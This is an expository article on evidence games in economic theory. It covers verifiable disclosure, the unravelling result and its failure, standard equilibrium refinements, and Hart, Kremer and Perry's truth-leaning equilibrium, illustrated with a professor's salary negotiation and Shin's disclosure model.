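# Choosing among equilibria in evidence games: truth-telling, commitment and rival selection criteria

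## What an evidence game is

In game theory, an evidence game is a model of communication between a sender, who holds some verifiable evidence, and a receiver, who holds none and must choose a reward. The sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, and he wants the highest possible reward whatever evidence he holds. The receiver wants the reward to match the sender's true worth. Job candidates, defendants in court and firms that report to investors are all roughly in the sender's position. A listed company, for example, commits a crime if it publishes false figures, but it is often allowed to withhold true ones, and outsiders can seldom tell when it does.

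The name comes from Hart, Kremer and Perry's *Evidence Games* (2016), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2017. Such games can have several equilibria, or self-consistent ways for the two sides to behave, and some look absurd. Hart and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing among them, called truth-leaning equilibrium, and proved that it gives the receiver as much as a binding promise made in advance could.

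### The professor and the dean

"Evidence Games: Truth and Commitment" opens with the example of a salary negotiation. A dean wants to pay a professor as close to his value as possible, because paying too much wastes money and paying too little may make him leave. She asks whether he has any evidence of his worth, such as a journal's decision on a recent paper. There is a 50% chance that he has none, in which case his expected value is 60. There is a 25% chance that he has good news and is worth 90, and a 25% chance that he has bad news and is worth 30.

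| What the professor has | Probability | Value | What he can show | Equilibrium salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 25% | 90 | the good evidence, or nothing | 90 |
| No evidence | 50% | 60 | nothing | 50 |
| Bad evidence | 25% | 30 | the bad evidence, or nothing | 50 |

We can work out the salaries in the last column as follows. Only a professor worth 90 can produce good evidence, so the dean pays 90 when she sees it. He shows it because silence always groups him with professors worth less, and so earns him less than 90. Likewise, only a professor worth 30 can produce bad evidence, so the dean pays 30 when she sees it.

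The professor with no evidence has to stay silent, and the professor with bad evidence may also stay silent. If the one with bad evidence never does, a silent professor is worth 60 to the dean. If he always does, a silent professor is worth (50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75% = 50. If he does so some of the time, the value is between 50 and 60. Silence therefore pays him at least 50, compared with 30 for showing his evidence, so he always hides it and the salary for silence is 50.

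Concealment hurts the professor who has no evidence. He is worth 60 but is paid 50, because he can't prove that he is hiding nothing. The professor who hides bad news gains 20 at his expense. There are half as many professors with bad news as with no evidence, so the gains and losses cancel out, and the average salary is 60, the same as the average value.

### The model

In its general form, an evidence game has a finite list of types with known probabilities. Each type consists of a set of pieces of evidence and a value, which is the reward the receiver would choose if she knew the type. The sender learns his type, sends a message, and receives a numerical reward.

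A sender can tell the whole truth by showing all his evidence, or a partial truth by showing only the evidence that some type with less evidence has. Messages can therefore be labeled by type, so that "sending message *s*" means showing exactly the evidence that type *s* has. A professor with both an acceptance letter and a rejection letter can send four messages (both letters, either one alone, or neither), provided that each corresponds to a type that might exist. Showing a subset that no type has, such as the second referee's report alone, would immediately reveal that he had left something out. Hart and colleagues prove that allowing such messages does not change their main result.

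Later arguments rely mainly on two properties of this relation. It is reflexive, meaning that every type can send its own message, and transitive, meaning that if type *t* can pass for *s*, and *s* can pass for *r*, then *t* can pass for *r*. Both properties follow immediately if evidence comes in pieces that one can leave out, but other structures have them too. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) uses the same model for an entrepreneur who picks which customer reviews to show an investor, and for a prosecutor whose investigation proceeds in stages.

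In the model, someone with more evidence need not have a higher value. The professor with a rejection letter, for example, has more evidence than the professor with no evidence, but is worth less.

The sender's payoff is the reward, regardless of his type or message, so every type wants a larger reward. The receiver's payoff depends on both the type and the reward. Her expected payoff is assumed to be single-peaked, meaning that for every belief she might hold about the type, it rises with the reward up to one best level and falls beyond it.

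The standard case is quadratic loss, where the receiver's loss from giving *x* to a type worth *v* is (*x* − *v*)². If she assigns probability *q*(*t*) to type *t*, her expected payoff is −Σ *q*(*t*)(*x* − *v*(*t*))². Because the probabilities sum to one, the slope of this in *x* is 2(Σ *q*(*t*)*v*(*t*) − *x*). Her payoff therefore rises until *x* reaches the expected value Σ *q*(*t*)*v*(*t*) and falls after that. This single peak makes the expected value the best reward, which is why the dean's salaries above were averages. It also means that under quadratic loss every equilibrium gives the sender the same reward on average before he learns his type. Equilibria differ in how they divide that average among the types, and in how closely the rewards match the types' values.

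The words "for every belief" matter because averaging two single-peaked payoffs can produce two peaks. In an example from Hart and colleagues, the receiver's payoff at rewards of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 is 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8 from one type, and 8, 7, 4, 3 and 0 from another. Each list has a single peak. A receiver who thinks the two types equally likely expects 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, so −1 and 1 are both best rewards. Strictly concave payoffs (curves that bend downwards everywhere) avoid this, and Rappoport assumes them.

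Single-peakedness implies betweenness, which means that the best reward for a mixture of groups lies between the best rewards for the groups taken separately. This holds because the receiver's payoff from every group, and therefore from the mixture, rises with the reward below the lowest of the separate best rewards and falls above the highest. In the professor's case, silence mixes a group worth 60 with a group worth 30 and earns 50. If the payoff functions are smooth, the mixture's best reward lies strictly between the lowest and the highest whenever the groups' best rewards differ.

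Under betweenness, a pool of senders can raise the payoff of its weaker members, but it can never earn more than the best of the groups inside it would earn alone. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) restates the model by assuming betweenness directly. It defines an evidence game as any disclosure game with betweenness and a reflexive, transitive message structure, and treats single-peakedness as one way to justify betweenness.

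### Hard evidence, cheap talk and costly signals

Hard evidence is evidence that the sender can withhold but not fabricate. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates what counts as hard evidence with a jeweller and a doctor. A jeweller can state a diamond's weight and guarantee it, since anyone can put the stone on a scale. But a third party couldn't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world.

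The doctor's boast is cheap talk, which proves nothing because any doctor could say it. Gieczewski and Titova describe pure cheap talk as the case where every type can send every message. If all types also want the highest reward, as in an evidence game, such messages cannot separate them, because every type would send whichever message earned the most. Cheap talk can carry information when types want different things, say when one employee would like a larger job and another would not, but evidence games exclude such differences by assumption.

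Costly signalling separates people in a different way. In Michael Spence's account of education, the first example of signalling in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), talented workers get more schooling than less talented ones to show employers that they are talented. Anyone may enrol, but the cost of enrolling differs from person to person. The professor's acceptance letter, by contrast, costs him nothing to show, and it convinces the dean only because the other two types do not have one.

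### Unravelling, and why it stops

Grossman and Milgrom both concluded that a seller who can keep quiet but cannot lie will reveal everything he knows, as long as buyers know that he is fully informed.

Grossman illustrates the unravelling result with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say anything true about it. Suppose he says that there are at least six. A buyer can reason that if there were seven, he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price, so there must be exactly six. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes by the same reasoning that the box is empty. Buyers read every vague statement as the worst case consistent with it, so a seller who expects this does best to give the exact number.

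Milgrom's proof reaches this conclusion without arguing one step at a time. His salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can always report all of them exactly. In equilibrium, the buyer's estimate of quality after his report can never be lower than the data justify, or he would have reported everything instead. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either. They therefore match the data in every case.

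The same thing would happen to the professor if the dean knew that he had heard from the journal. If he had an acceptance, he would show it and earn 90. Only professors with rejections would then stay silent, so staying silent would earn 30, the same as showing the rejection letter.

All of this depends on the receiver knowing that there is something to hide. Milgrom noted that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested making the number of data random and unverifiable, but didn't pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up the problem in accounting, to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment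 of Managers*, developed the answer. When a manager says nothing, investors can't tell whether he has bad news or no news, so only part of the information comes out.

How much stays hidden can be worked out. Let *u* be the probability that the manager has learned nothing, *m* the average value of a firm, and *F*(*x*) the probability that a firm's value is at most *x*. An informed manager discloses if the value is above some threshold τ. The silent firms are a mixture of those whose managers know nothing, worth *m* on average, and those whose managers know that the value is below τ. Investors price a silent firm at the average of this mixture. At the threshold the manager must be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet, so that price equals τ, a property that Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, also use. Writing out the average and rearranging gives

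*u*(*m* − τ) = (1 − *u*) × (the area under *F* up to τ).

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, state a version with an added disclosure cost, which reduces to this one when the cost is zero. As τ rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so the two are equal at exactly one value of τ.

If firm values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the equation gives τ = 100√*u* / (1 + √*u*). If a quarter of managers are uninformed, the informed ones hide everything below about 33. If only one in a hundred is uninformed, they hide everything below about 9. So even a small chance that a manager is uninformed lets informed managers hide a good deal of bad news, though the threshold falls to zero as that chance does.

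The example of the professor and the dean is Dye's situation with three types. Rappoport lists other reasons unravelling can fail, including senders whose preferences depend on their type and senders who must pay to disclose, but evidence games exclude both. They still include the type that cannot prove it has nothing, and they allow this on many dimensions at once, so a sender may hold some pieces of evidence and lack others.

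### Equilibrium and off-path messages

So far, "equilibrium" has meant only that neither side would want to change its strategy. The exact definition matters because the simplest one allows implausible behaviour.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side can gain by changing only its own. The salaries of 90 and 50 are part of one such equilibrium. In another, no professor ever shows anything and the dean pays 60 whatever she sees. A professor gains nothing by producing a letter, since it would not change his pay, and 60 is the right salary for silence if everyone is silent. The flaw is in the dean's plan for a letter she never receives. If a professor did show her an acceptance letter, she would know that he was worth 90 and would not want to pay him 60. Milgrom found the same problem in his sales game, where one Nash equilibrium has a buyer who plans to ignore even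 the most precise report.

An off-path message is one that nobody sends in the equilibrium under study. Nash equilibrium puts no limits on the receiver's response to such a message, because a foolish response that she never has to carry out does not lower her payoff.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium closes this gap by giving the receiver a belief after every possible message, sent or not. Titova and Zhang (2025) state its conditions in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. The sender picks the best message available to him, and the receiver responds as well as she can given her belief. After a message that some type sends, her belief follows Bayes' rule, so she weights each type by how likely it was to send that message. After an off-path message, one that no type sends, Bayes' rule doesn't apply because it would involve dividing by zero. Even then, her belief can put weight only on types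 that could have sent the message.

This is enough to single out one equilibrium in the professor example. In the equilibrium where everyone earns 60, the acceptance letter is off path. Only a professor worth 90 can have one, so the dean must pay 90 on seeing it. That professor will therefore show the letter, which breaks the equilibrium. In the equilibrium with salaries of 90 and 50, the rejection letter is off path. Only a professor worth 30 can have one, and a salary of 30 gives him no reason to show it, so this equilibrium survives. Hart and colleagues reach the same single outcome with sequential equilibrium, which is closely related to perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

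This works because only one type can produce each letter. If two types could produce the same unused letter, the dean could attribute it to either type or to any mixture of the two, and both might stay silent if that attribution were pessimistic enough.

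## Why several equilibria survive the standard tests

Hart and colleagues create this problem by adding one more type to the example of the professor and the dean. Two types can then produce the same letter, and there is a second equilibrium in which nobody shows any evidence. This second equilibrium looks implausible, but it passes every test that game theorists normally use to rule out such equilibria.

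### A professor with mixed evidence

In the new version, the professor has only good evidence with probability 20%, in which case he is worth 102. With probability 5% he has mixed evidence, such as an acceptance letter for one paper and a rejection letter for another, in which case he is worth 42. The other two types are unchanged.

| What the professor has | Probability | Value | What he can show | Salary if evidence is informative | Salary if everyone is silent |
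|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 20% | 102 | the acceptance, or nothing | 90 | 60 |
| Mixed evidence | 5% | 42 | both letters, either one, or nothing | 90 | 60 |
| No evidence | 50% | 60 | nothing | 50 | 60 |
| Bad evidence | 25% | 30 | the rejection, or nothing | 50 | 60 |

In the informative equilibrium, everyone with an acceptance letter shows only that letter, and everyone else stays silent. The dean pays 90 for the acceptance letter, which is (20% × 102 + 5% × 42) / 25%, and 50 for silence, as in the original example. Nobody gains by deviating. Showing both letters would reveal the mixed type and earn 42. A rejection letter alone could come from someone worth 30 or someone worth 42, so it would earn at most 42.

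In the uninformative equilibrium, everyone stays silent and earns the average value of 60. Showing the rejection letter still earns at most 42, so the only tempting deviation is to show the acceptance letter alone. If the dean then assigns probability *q* to the mixed type, she pays 42*q* + 102(1 − *q*) = 102 − 60*q*, which is at most 60 only if *q* is at least 70%.

This belief is strange because, of the professors who have an acceptance letter, only 20% have mixed evidence and 80% have only good evidence. To get from 20% to 70% by Bayes' rule, she would have to think a professor with mixed evidence is more than nine times as likely to show the acceptance letter alone as one with only good evidence. Hart and colleagues say that such a belief is possible in a sequential equilibrium but hard to justify.

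No other list of salaries is possible in equilibrium. Silence always earns at least 49.5, because the professor with no evidence has to stay silent, so nobody shows a rejection letter. If the acceptance letter earns more than silence, both types who have it show it, and the salaries are 90 and 50. Otherwise everyone earns the same salary, which must be 60.

The average salary is 60 in both equilibria. Moving from the uninformative equilibrium to the informative one raises the salary of each professor with an acceptance letter by 30 and lowers everyone else's by 10. The dean gains overall, since her expected squared error falls from 594 to 294, but her salaries become less accurate for two of the four types. She overpays the mixed type by 48 instead of 18, and underpays the professor with no evidence by 10 instead of paying him exactly his value. Her gain comes from the other two types, whose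 salaries move closer to their values.

### Tests based on mistakes

A refinement is a condition that removes implausible equilibria. Some refinements explain the receiver's beliefs about off-path messages by assuming that people occasionally make mistakes.

Sequential equilibrium is one of the standard tests. *Equilibrium Refinements* (Manea, 2016) defines it as requiring that each player choose optimally given their beliefs and that these beliefs be consistent. Suppose every player takes every available action with at least some small probability, so that Bayes' rule applies everywhere. Beliefs are consistent if they are the limit of what Bayes' rule gives as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

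This definition doesn't restrict which mistakes are more common. Suppose that the good type shows the acceptance letter by mistake with probability *ε*, and the mixed type shows it alone with probability 10*ε*. However small *ε* is, the dean's belief that she is facing the mixed type is then

(5% × 10*ε*) / (5% × 10*ε* + 20% × *ε*) = 5/7, or about 71%.

This is above the 70% that she needs, so the uninformative equilibrium is sequential.

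Trembling-hand perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1975, requires each player's strategy to remain a best reply when the others make mistakes with small probability. Manea gives the theorem that every perfect equilibrium of a finite game is also sequential, so perfection is at least as demanding as sequential equilibrium. To make the professor's game finite, suppose salaries must be whole numbers. With the same mistakes as before, the dean's best salary is still 60 for silence and is 59 for the acceptance letter. If her own mistakes are rare enough, they can't close that gap, so silence remains the professor's best choice. The uninformative equilibrium is therefore perfect too.

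Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, makes a similar argument about a courtroom, where a prosecutor wants a conviction and chooses what evidence to present. In what Jiang calls the trivial equilibrium, the prosecutor never presents any evidence, and the jury always acquits because it has learned nothing and must presume innocence. Nobody would expect this in a real court.

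In this game the prosecutor loses every case, so he is indifferent between disclosing evidence and staying silent, and the jury's mistakes can determine which he prefers. Jiang supposes that the jury convicts by mistake less often after seeing evidence than after seeing none, which makes silence the prosecutor's best choice. Jiang also supposes that the prosecutor discloses evidence of innocence by mistake more often than evidence of guilt, so the jury can take any disclosure as a sign that the prosecutor's evidence as a whole favours acquittal. As the mistakes become rarer, play approaches the trivial equilibrium, which is therefore both perfect and sequential.

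The argument works only if a prosecutor with a weak case could also have the incriminating evidence, just as the mixed professor has an acceptance letter. If only a prosecutor with a strong case could produce a particular piece of evidence, the jury would have to convict on seeing it.

### Tests based on who would gain

Other refinements depend on which types have a reason to send an unexpected message. Economists developed them for signalling games such as Spence's model of education, where they often work well.

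The best-known test is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. Wolitzky (2024) defines it in *Lecture 3* of a graduate course at MIT. For each off-path message, the receiver rules out any type that would do worse by sending it than in equilibrium, even if she gave the most favourable response that some belief could justify. The equilibrium fails if some type would then gain by sending the message, whatever she believed about the remaining types.

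In Wolitzky's version of Spence's model, a worker with productivity *θ* pays *s*/*θ* for *s* units of schooling, and employers pay the productivity they expect. Suppose that productivity is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and that no worker gets any schooling, so everyone earns 1.5. If a worker then gets 0.75 units of schooling, his wage can be at most 2. With productivity 1, he would be left with at most 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is less than the 1.5 he earned without schooling. With productivity 2, he could be left with 2 − 0.375 = 1.625, which is more. Employers must therefore conclude that his productivity is 2 and pay him 2, so the equilibrium without schooling fails.

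The same reasoning doesn't let the dean rule out either type who could show the acceptance letter. Depending on her beliefs, she might pay anything from 42 to 102 for it. Both types earn 60 in the uninformative equilibrium and would gain if she paid 102, so she may still believe that she is facing the mixed type and pay 42. Wolitzky explains the criterion as a speech in which the sender says that he would have no reason to send this message unless he were one of the types who could gain from it. Both the good and the mixed professor could give this speech.

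A stricter test, called D1, compares how readily the types would deviate. In the version in Cho and Sobel (1990), *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, the receiver rules out a type if some other type would strictly gain from every response that leaves the first type at least as well off as in equilibrium. This is useful in Spence's model because a more productive worker will accept extra schooling for a smaller rise in pay. But the good and mixed professors are both willing to show the acceptance letter for a salary of 60 or more, and both strictly gain only above 60. Since neither strictly gains at exactly 60, D1 doesn't rule out either type in favor of the other.

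*Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) introduced a weaker condition called divinity. In Wolitzky's account, the receiver may still give weight to the types that D1 would rule out, but no more than she did before the message. D1 rules out neither type here, so divinity doesn't restrict the dean's beliefs either.

Two further tests are stricter than D1. Under universal divinity, the receiver rules out a type if, for every response that would make the type willing to deviate, some other type would strictly gain from deviating. The other type can differ from one response to the next. The never-a-weak-best-response test applies this condition only to responses that leave the type exactly indifferent, which makes it easier to rule the type out.

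Wolitzky shows the difference between D1 and the never-a-weak-best-response test with a firm of high, medium or low quality that decides whether to hire a worker. In one equilibrium no firm hires, because a hired worker would assume the firm was of low quality and make little effort. This equilibrium passes D1 because neither of the better firms would strictly gain from hiring in every case where the low-quality firm would be willing to hire. But in each of those cases at least one of the better firms would strictly gain, so the equilibrium fails the never-a-weak-best-response test.

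This depends on the firms caring to different degrees about the worker's effort, and professors do not differ in that way. The only salary that leaves the mixed type indifferent is 60, which also leaves the good type indifferent, so neither of the stricter tests rules out either type. Cho and Sobel prove more generally that D1, universal divinity and the never-a-weak-best-response test are equivalent when all types rank the receiver's responses the same way. To get a unique prediction, they need further assumptions, including that types with better information find certain signals easier to send, which is never true in an evidence game.

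### Why the tie protects the uninformative equilibrium

Hart and colleagues explain why these tests always allow the receiver to take an unexpected message at face value, that is, to attribute it to the type for which it is the whole truth. In equilibrium, a type earns at least as much as any type it can imitate. So among the types that could send the message, the one for which it is the whole truth earns the least, or ties for the least, and has at least as much reason to deviate as any other.

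If the mixed professor earned more than the good one, D1 would require the dean to rule out the mixed type and take the acceptance letter at face value. When everyone earns 60, D1 allows this but doesn't require it. Gieczewski and Titova note that the intuitive criterion and D1 don't help when the types are equally plausible deviators. They instead check whether a group of types could credibly announce a joint deviation, as the good and mixed professors could by both promising to show the acceptance letter.

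Even a very small bonus for telling the whole truth, as in the definition of truth-leaning equilibrium, would break this tie. The good professor would then show his acceptance letter for slightly less than 60, but the mixed professor would not, because for him that letter alone is only part of the truth. D1 would therefore rule out the mixed type. Hart and colleagues credit Phil Reny with observing that D1, universal divinity and the never-a-weak-best-response test all lead to the face-value belief once there is such a bonus, although the intuitive criterion does not.

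One could instead require the dean to keep the original odds among the types that could have sent an unexpected message. She would then put 80% probability on the good type and 20% on the mixed type, and pay 90 for the acceptance letter. This requirement removes the uninformative equilibrium here, but Hart and colleagues show that it doesn't always do so.

One counterexample has four equally likely types, worth 0, 3, 10 and 11. The type worth 3 has the least evidence, the types worth 10 and 11 each have additional evidence, and the type worth 0 can imitate all the others. If all four send the message of the type worth 3, each earns the average of 6. Under the original odds, a type would earn only 5 by sending the message of the type worth 10, or 5.5 by sending that of the type worth 11, because either message could equally well come from the type worth 0. No type deviates, even though another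 equilibrium, with rewards of 7, 3, 7 and 7 respectively, gives the receiver a higher payoff.

### Choosing an equilibrium case by case

Economists who wanted to apply disclosure models still had to choose an equilibrium. Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, studied how interested parties' disclosures affect prices in financial markets. Shin (2006), in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift*, restates the same basic model. A firm has several projects, and its manager learns how some of them turned out before the market does. He can prove any success or failure he knows about and wants the share price as high as possible. Investors set the price equal to the firm's expected value.

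As in Dye's model, full disclosure is not an equilibrium, because investors can't tell a hidden failure from an undecided project. Shin focuses on an equilibrium in which the manager reports every success and hides every failure, which Shin calls the sanitization strategy. He acknowledges that more complicated equilibria exist and that beliefs in such games are hard to pin down, but chooses this one because it is simple and intuitive.

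The beliefs that support it are odd, as a small example shows. Suppose a firm has four projects, each with a 50% chance of success, and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result. The firm is worth 1 if every project fails, and each success doubles its value, so an undecided project multiplies the firm's expected value by 1.5. If managers hide all their failures, a project that the manager doesn't mention has a one-in-three chance of having succeeded, and multiplies the expected value by 4/3. A manager who reports nothing therefore gets a price of (4/3)⁴, or about 3.16.

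A manager who knows of one failure and nothing else has a firm worth 1.5³, or about 3.38. If investors took a report of one failure at face value, he would report it to get the higher price, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The equilibrium survives because investors assume that a manager who admits to any failure knows that every project he hasn't reported as a success has failed. In this example, they value the firm at 1. Hart and colleagues describe these beliefs as "not very reasonable". A manager is 32 times as likely to know of one failure and nothing else as to know that all four projects have failed.

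The prices don't depend on these beliefs. Hart and colleagues show that a truth-leaning equilibrium gives every manager the same price as Shin's. In the example, managers who know of no successes and at most one failure report everything they know. Those who know of two or more failures report either none or one, in proportions that keep the price at 3.16 for both reports. A manager who admitted to two failures would get at most 2.25 if investors took his report at face value, so he has no reason to admit them.

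Pae also studied disclosure models with several kinds of information, as did Guttman and colleagues, and each paper used a selection rule suited to its model. Hart and colleagues found that the equilibria chosen in these two papers, like Shin's, have the same outcomes as truth-leaning equilibria.

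## Truth-leaning equilibrium

Hart and colleagues choose among equilibria by changing the game slightly in favour of the whole truth. Senders get a small bonus for telling it, and they must tell it with at least some small probability. A truth-leaning equilibrium is a limit of the equilibria of these modified games as both changes shrink to zero. In the example of the professor with mixed evidence, only the informative equilibrium is truth-leaning.

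### The perturbed game

A perturbed evidence game has two small positive numbers, *ε*(*t*) and *δ*(*t*), for each type *t*. A sender of type *t* gets a bonus of *ε*(*t*) on top of the reward if he sends message *t*, the whole truth, and he must send that message with probability at least *δ*(*t*). The receiver's payoff does not change.

An equilibrium of the original game is truth-leaning if it is the limit of Nash equilibria of such perturbed games as all the bonuses and minimum probabilities go to zero. In the perturbed games, every message has positive probability, so Bayes' rule always applies and no stronger concept than Nash equilibrium is needed.

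Suppose that every bonus is 1 and every minimum probability is 1% for the four types of professor. In one equilibrium, the good professor always shows his acceptance letter. The mixed professor shows only the acceptance letter 99% of the time and both letters 1% of the time. The professor with bad evidence stays silent 99% of the time. The dean pays 90.10 for the acceptance letter, 50.07 for silence, 42 for both letters and 30 for the rejection letter. No professor wants to change what he does, because even with the bonus, the mixed professor would get only 43 for showing everything, and the one with bad evidence only 31. As the bonuses and minimum probabilities shrink to zero, the salary for the acceptance letter approaches 90 and the salary for silence approaches 50.

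No equilibrium of the perturbed game comes close to the uninformative one. Suppose that the good professor sometimes stayed silent. Silence would then have to pay at least 1 more than the acceptance letter, because he also gets a bonus for showing the letter. The mixed professor gets no bonus for showing that letter alone, so he would strictly prefer silence. The 1% minimum ensures that the good professor sometimes shows his letter, and since only he would show it alone, the dean would pay 102 for it. But silence pays at most 72, the salary if only the good professor and the one with no evidence stayed silent. The good professor would therefore prefer to show his letter, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction arises however small the bonus and the minimum probability are.

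### Two working conditions

Nobody wants to take limits of perturbed games every time, and Hart and colleagues show that two conditions on the original game do the same work:

1. If the whole truth is among a type's best messages, that type tells it for certain.
2. The receiver takes every unused message at face value.

Suppose that in a perturbed game type *t* sometimes sends another message, *s*. Then the reward for *s* must be at least the reward for message *t* plus the bonus, and so strictly higher than the reward for *t* alone. Any other type that can send *t* can also send *s*, because imitation is transitive, and does better by sending *s*. So only type *t* sends message *t*, which it still does with at least the minimum probability. When the receiver sees *t*, she therefore knows the sender's type and gives exactly that type's value. This still holds in the limit, which gives the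 second condition.

The first condition takes one more step because the bonus vanishes in the limit. Type *t* may then be indifferent between *t* and *s* but still sometimes send *s*. The reward for message *t* equals the value of type *t*, as before, so the reward for *s* does too. If type *t* now switches to the whole truth, the group sending *s* loses a member whose value equals the group's reward. With smooth payoffs, the best reward for the group stays the same, so the switch changes nobody's reward. Every truth-leaning equilibrium therefore has the same outcome as an equilibrium that satisfies both conditions.

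A truth-leaning equilibrium always exists in an evidence game. In a perturbed game, the sender's strategy determines the receiver's beliefs after every message, and single-peakedness gives her exactly one best reward for each belief. Her rewards therefore vary continuously with his strategy, so each perturbed game has an equilibrium by a standard fixed-point theorem. Because strategies and rewards are bounded, the equilibria of a sequence of perturbed games have a limit point, which is a truth-leaning equilibrium of the original game.

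Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* shows that truth-leaning equilibria also exist in games with infinitely many types, such as hedge funds whose trading records can be any length, if each group of types linked by chains of possible imitation contains only finitely many types that cannot imitate any other. For example, if every sender can claim to have no evidence, the only such type is the one with no evidence. However, a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the receiver has only finitely many actions.

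### Who tells the whole truth

The two conditions imply that a type that tells the whole truth gets at most its value, while a type that hides something gets more than its value. Among the professors, the good one and the one with no evidence tell the whole truth. The good one is worth 102 and earns 90, and the one with no evidence is worth 60 and earns 50. The mixed professor, worth 42, hides his rejection and earns 90, and the one with bad evidence, worth 30, hides it and earns 50.

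The proof has three steps.

- **If anybody sends message *t*, type *t* sends it for certain.** A type that imitates *t* could have sent anything that *t* can send, and it chose message *t*. So *t* is also a best message for type *t*, and the first condition applies. It follows that nobody imitates a type that hides something.
- **A type that hides something earns more than its value.** Nobody uses its whole truth as a message, so the receiver would take that message at face value and pay the type's value. Since the type doesn't send it, something else must pay more.
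- **A type that tells the whole truth earns at most its value.** Everyone who imitates it is hiding something, and so is worth less than the reward they share. If the truthful type were also worth less than that reward, everyone sending the message would be, and by betweenness the receiver would pay less.

So an imitator is worth less than the reward it shares with the type it imitates, and that type is worth at least as much as the reward. No type imitates one of equal or lower value. This fails in the uninformative equilibrium, where a professor worth 102 imitates one worth 60.

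Only low-value types have a reason to pretend, so the receiver gives a smaller reward for the message they copy. As a result, honest senders lose and those who hide something gain, which Hart and colleagues concede may sound strange.

In a truth-leaning equilibrium, everyone tells the whole truth if more evidence always means at least as high a value, because no sender can gain by imitating another type. The reward for each message is either the value of the type whose whole truth it is or the reward that type earns, whichever is smaller. Truth-leaning equilibria of the same game can therefore differ only in how indifferent senders split among equally rewarded messages. Hart and colleagues prove that all of these equilibria have the same outcome, and that no equilibrium is better for the receiver.

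### What happens without the bonus or the minimum probability

Each of the two perturbations needs its own justification, but dropping either can bring back the bad outcome, even if it is dropped for only one type. Hart and colleagues show this with an example that has the professor's evidence structure and simpler numbers. The four types are equally likely, and the receiver has quadratic loss.

| What the sender has | Value | Truth-leaning reward | Uninformative reward |
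|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixed evidence | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| No evidence | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Bad evidence | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The first case removes the good type's bonus and sets every other bonus at 0.01 and every minimum probability at 1%. This allows an equilibrium in which the good type shows its evidence only 1% of the time. The mixed type shows the good evidence alone about 3% of the time, so about three in four senders of this message are mixed. The receiver pays about (6 + 3 × 2)/4 = 3 for it, the same as for silence, so the good type is indifferent and has no reason to show its evidence more often. As the perturbations shrink, nearly everyone ends up silent and earns 3.

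Now suppose the good type has its bonus back but no minimum probability. If nobody shows the good evidence alone, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the receiver believes after that message, so the receiver may attribute it to the mixed type and give a reward of 2. Silence earns 3, and a bonus of 0.01 doesn't make up the difference, so everyone with good evidence stays silent.

The second gap is easier to repair than the first, because D1 can replace the minimum probability but not the bonus. Phil Reny observed that D1 leads to face-value beliefs once there is a bonus, so here the receiver would pay 6 for the good evidence. Without a bonus, D1 doesn't favour the good type over the mixed type.

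Face-value beliefs alone are not enough either. In another of Hart and colleagues' examples, three equally likely types are worth 0, 2 and 4. The type worth 0 can't imitate any other type, the type worth 4 can imitate only the type worth 0, and the type worth 2 can imitate both of the others. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, the type worth 2 imitates the type worth 4 and both earn 3, while the type worth 0 earns 0.

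But in another equilibrium, the type worth 2 imitates the type worth 4, which imitates the type worth 0. Every type gets a reward of 2. The only unused message is the whole truth of the type worth 2, and the receiver would reward it with 2, as face value requires. The type worth 4 gains nothing by telling the truth, because only the type worth 2 sends that message. It is indifferent, though, so a preference for truth in ties is enough to rule out this equilibrium.

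### Why the original odds are not enough

The less demanding rule has the receiver keep the original odds among the types that could have sent an unused message. It failed in the earlier example with four equally likely types worth 0, 3, 10 and 11. To illustrate, suppose the type worth 3 has no documents, the types worth 10 and 11 have one each, and the type worth 0 has both. At the original odds, showing either document earns less than the 6 that everyone gets by showing nothing.

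This rule wrongly counts the type worth 0 twice. It lowers the value of each document as if that type always showed it alone, but the type can't do this for both documents. If that type always imitated the type worth 10, the other document would be worth 11.

Face-value beliefs avoid the double counting. The two documents would earn 10 and 11 if nobody used them, so the silent equilibrium fails. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, the types worth 10 and 11 tell the whole truth, while the type worth 0 shows the first document with probability 3/7 and the second with probability 4/7. The rewards are then 10/(1 + 3/7) = 7 and 11/(1 + 4/7) = 7, so the type worth 0 is indifferent between the documents. It must mix because it would abandon whichever document brought the lower reward. The type worth 3 earns 3.

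### The same prices as in Shin's model

Hart and colleagues show how to build a truth-leaning equilibrium with the same prices as Shin's, in which managers hide all their failures.

In Shin's equilibrium, all managers who know of the same number of successes get the same price, the average value of their firms. Each additional known failure lowers a firm's value, so among these managers, those who know of few failures have firms worth at least the average, and those who know of many have firms worth less. Under another reporting strategy, the first group reports everything, while the second group reports all their successes but only as many failures as someone in the first group would.

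The remaining task is to divide the second group among these reports so that each earns the average. Each honest type's surplus, which imitators must cancel out, is its probability times the amount by which its value exceeds the average. The total surplus of the first group equals the total shortfall of the second, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Dividing the imitators in proportion to the surpluses therefore brings every report to the same price. A manager who admitted to more failures would get only the face value of his report, which is below average.

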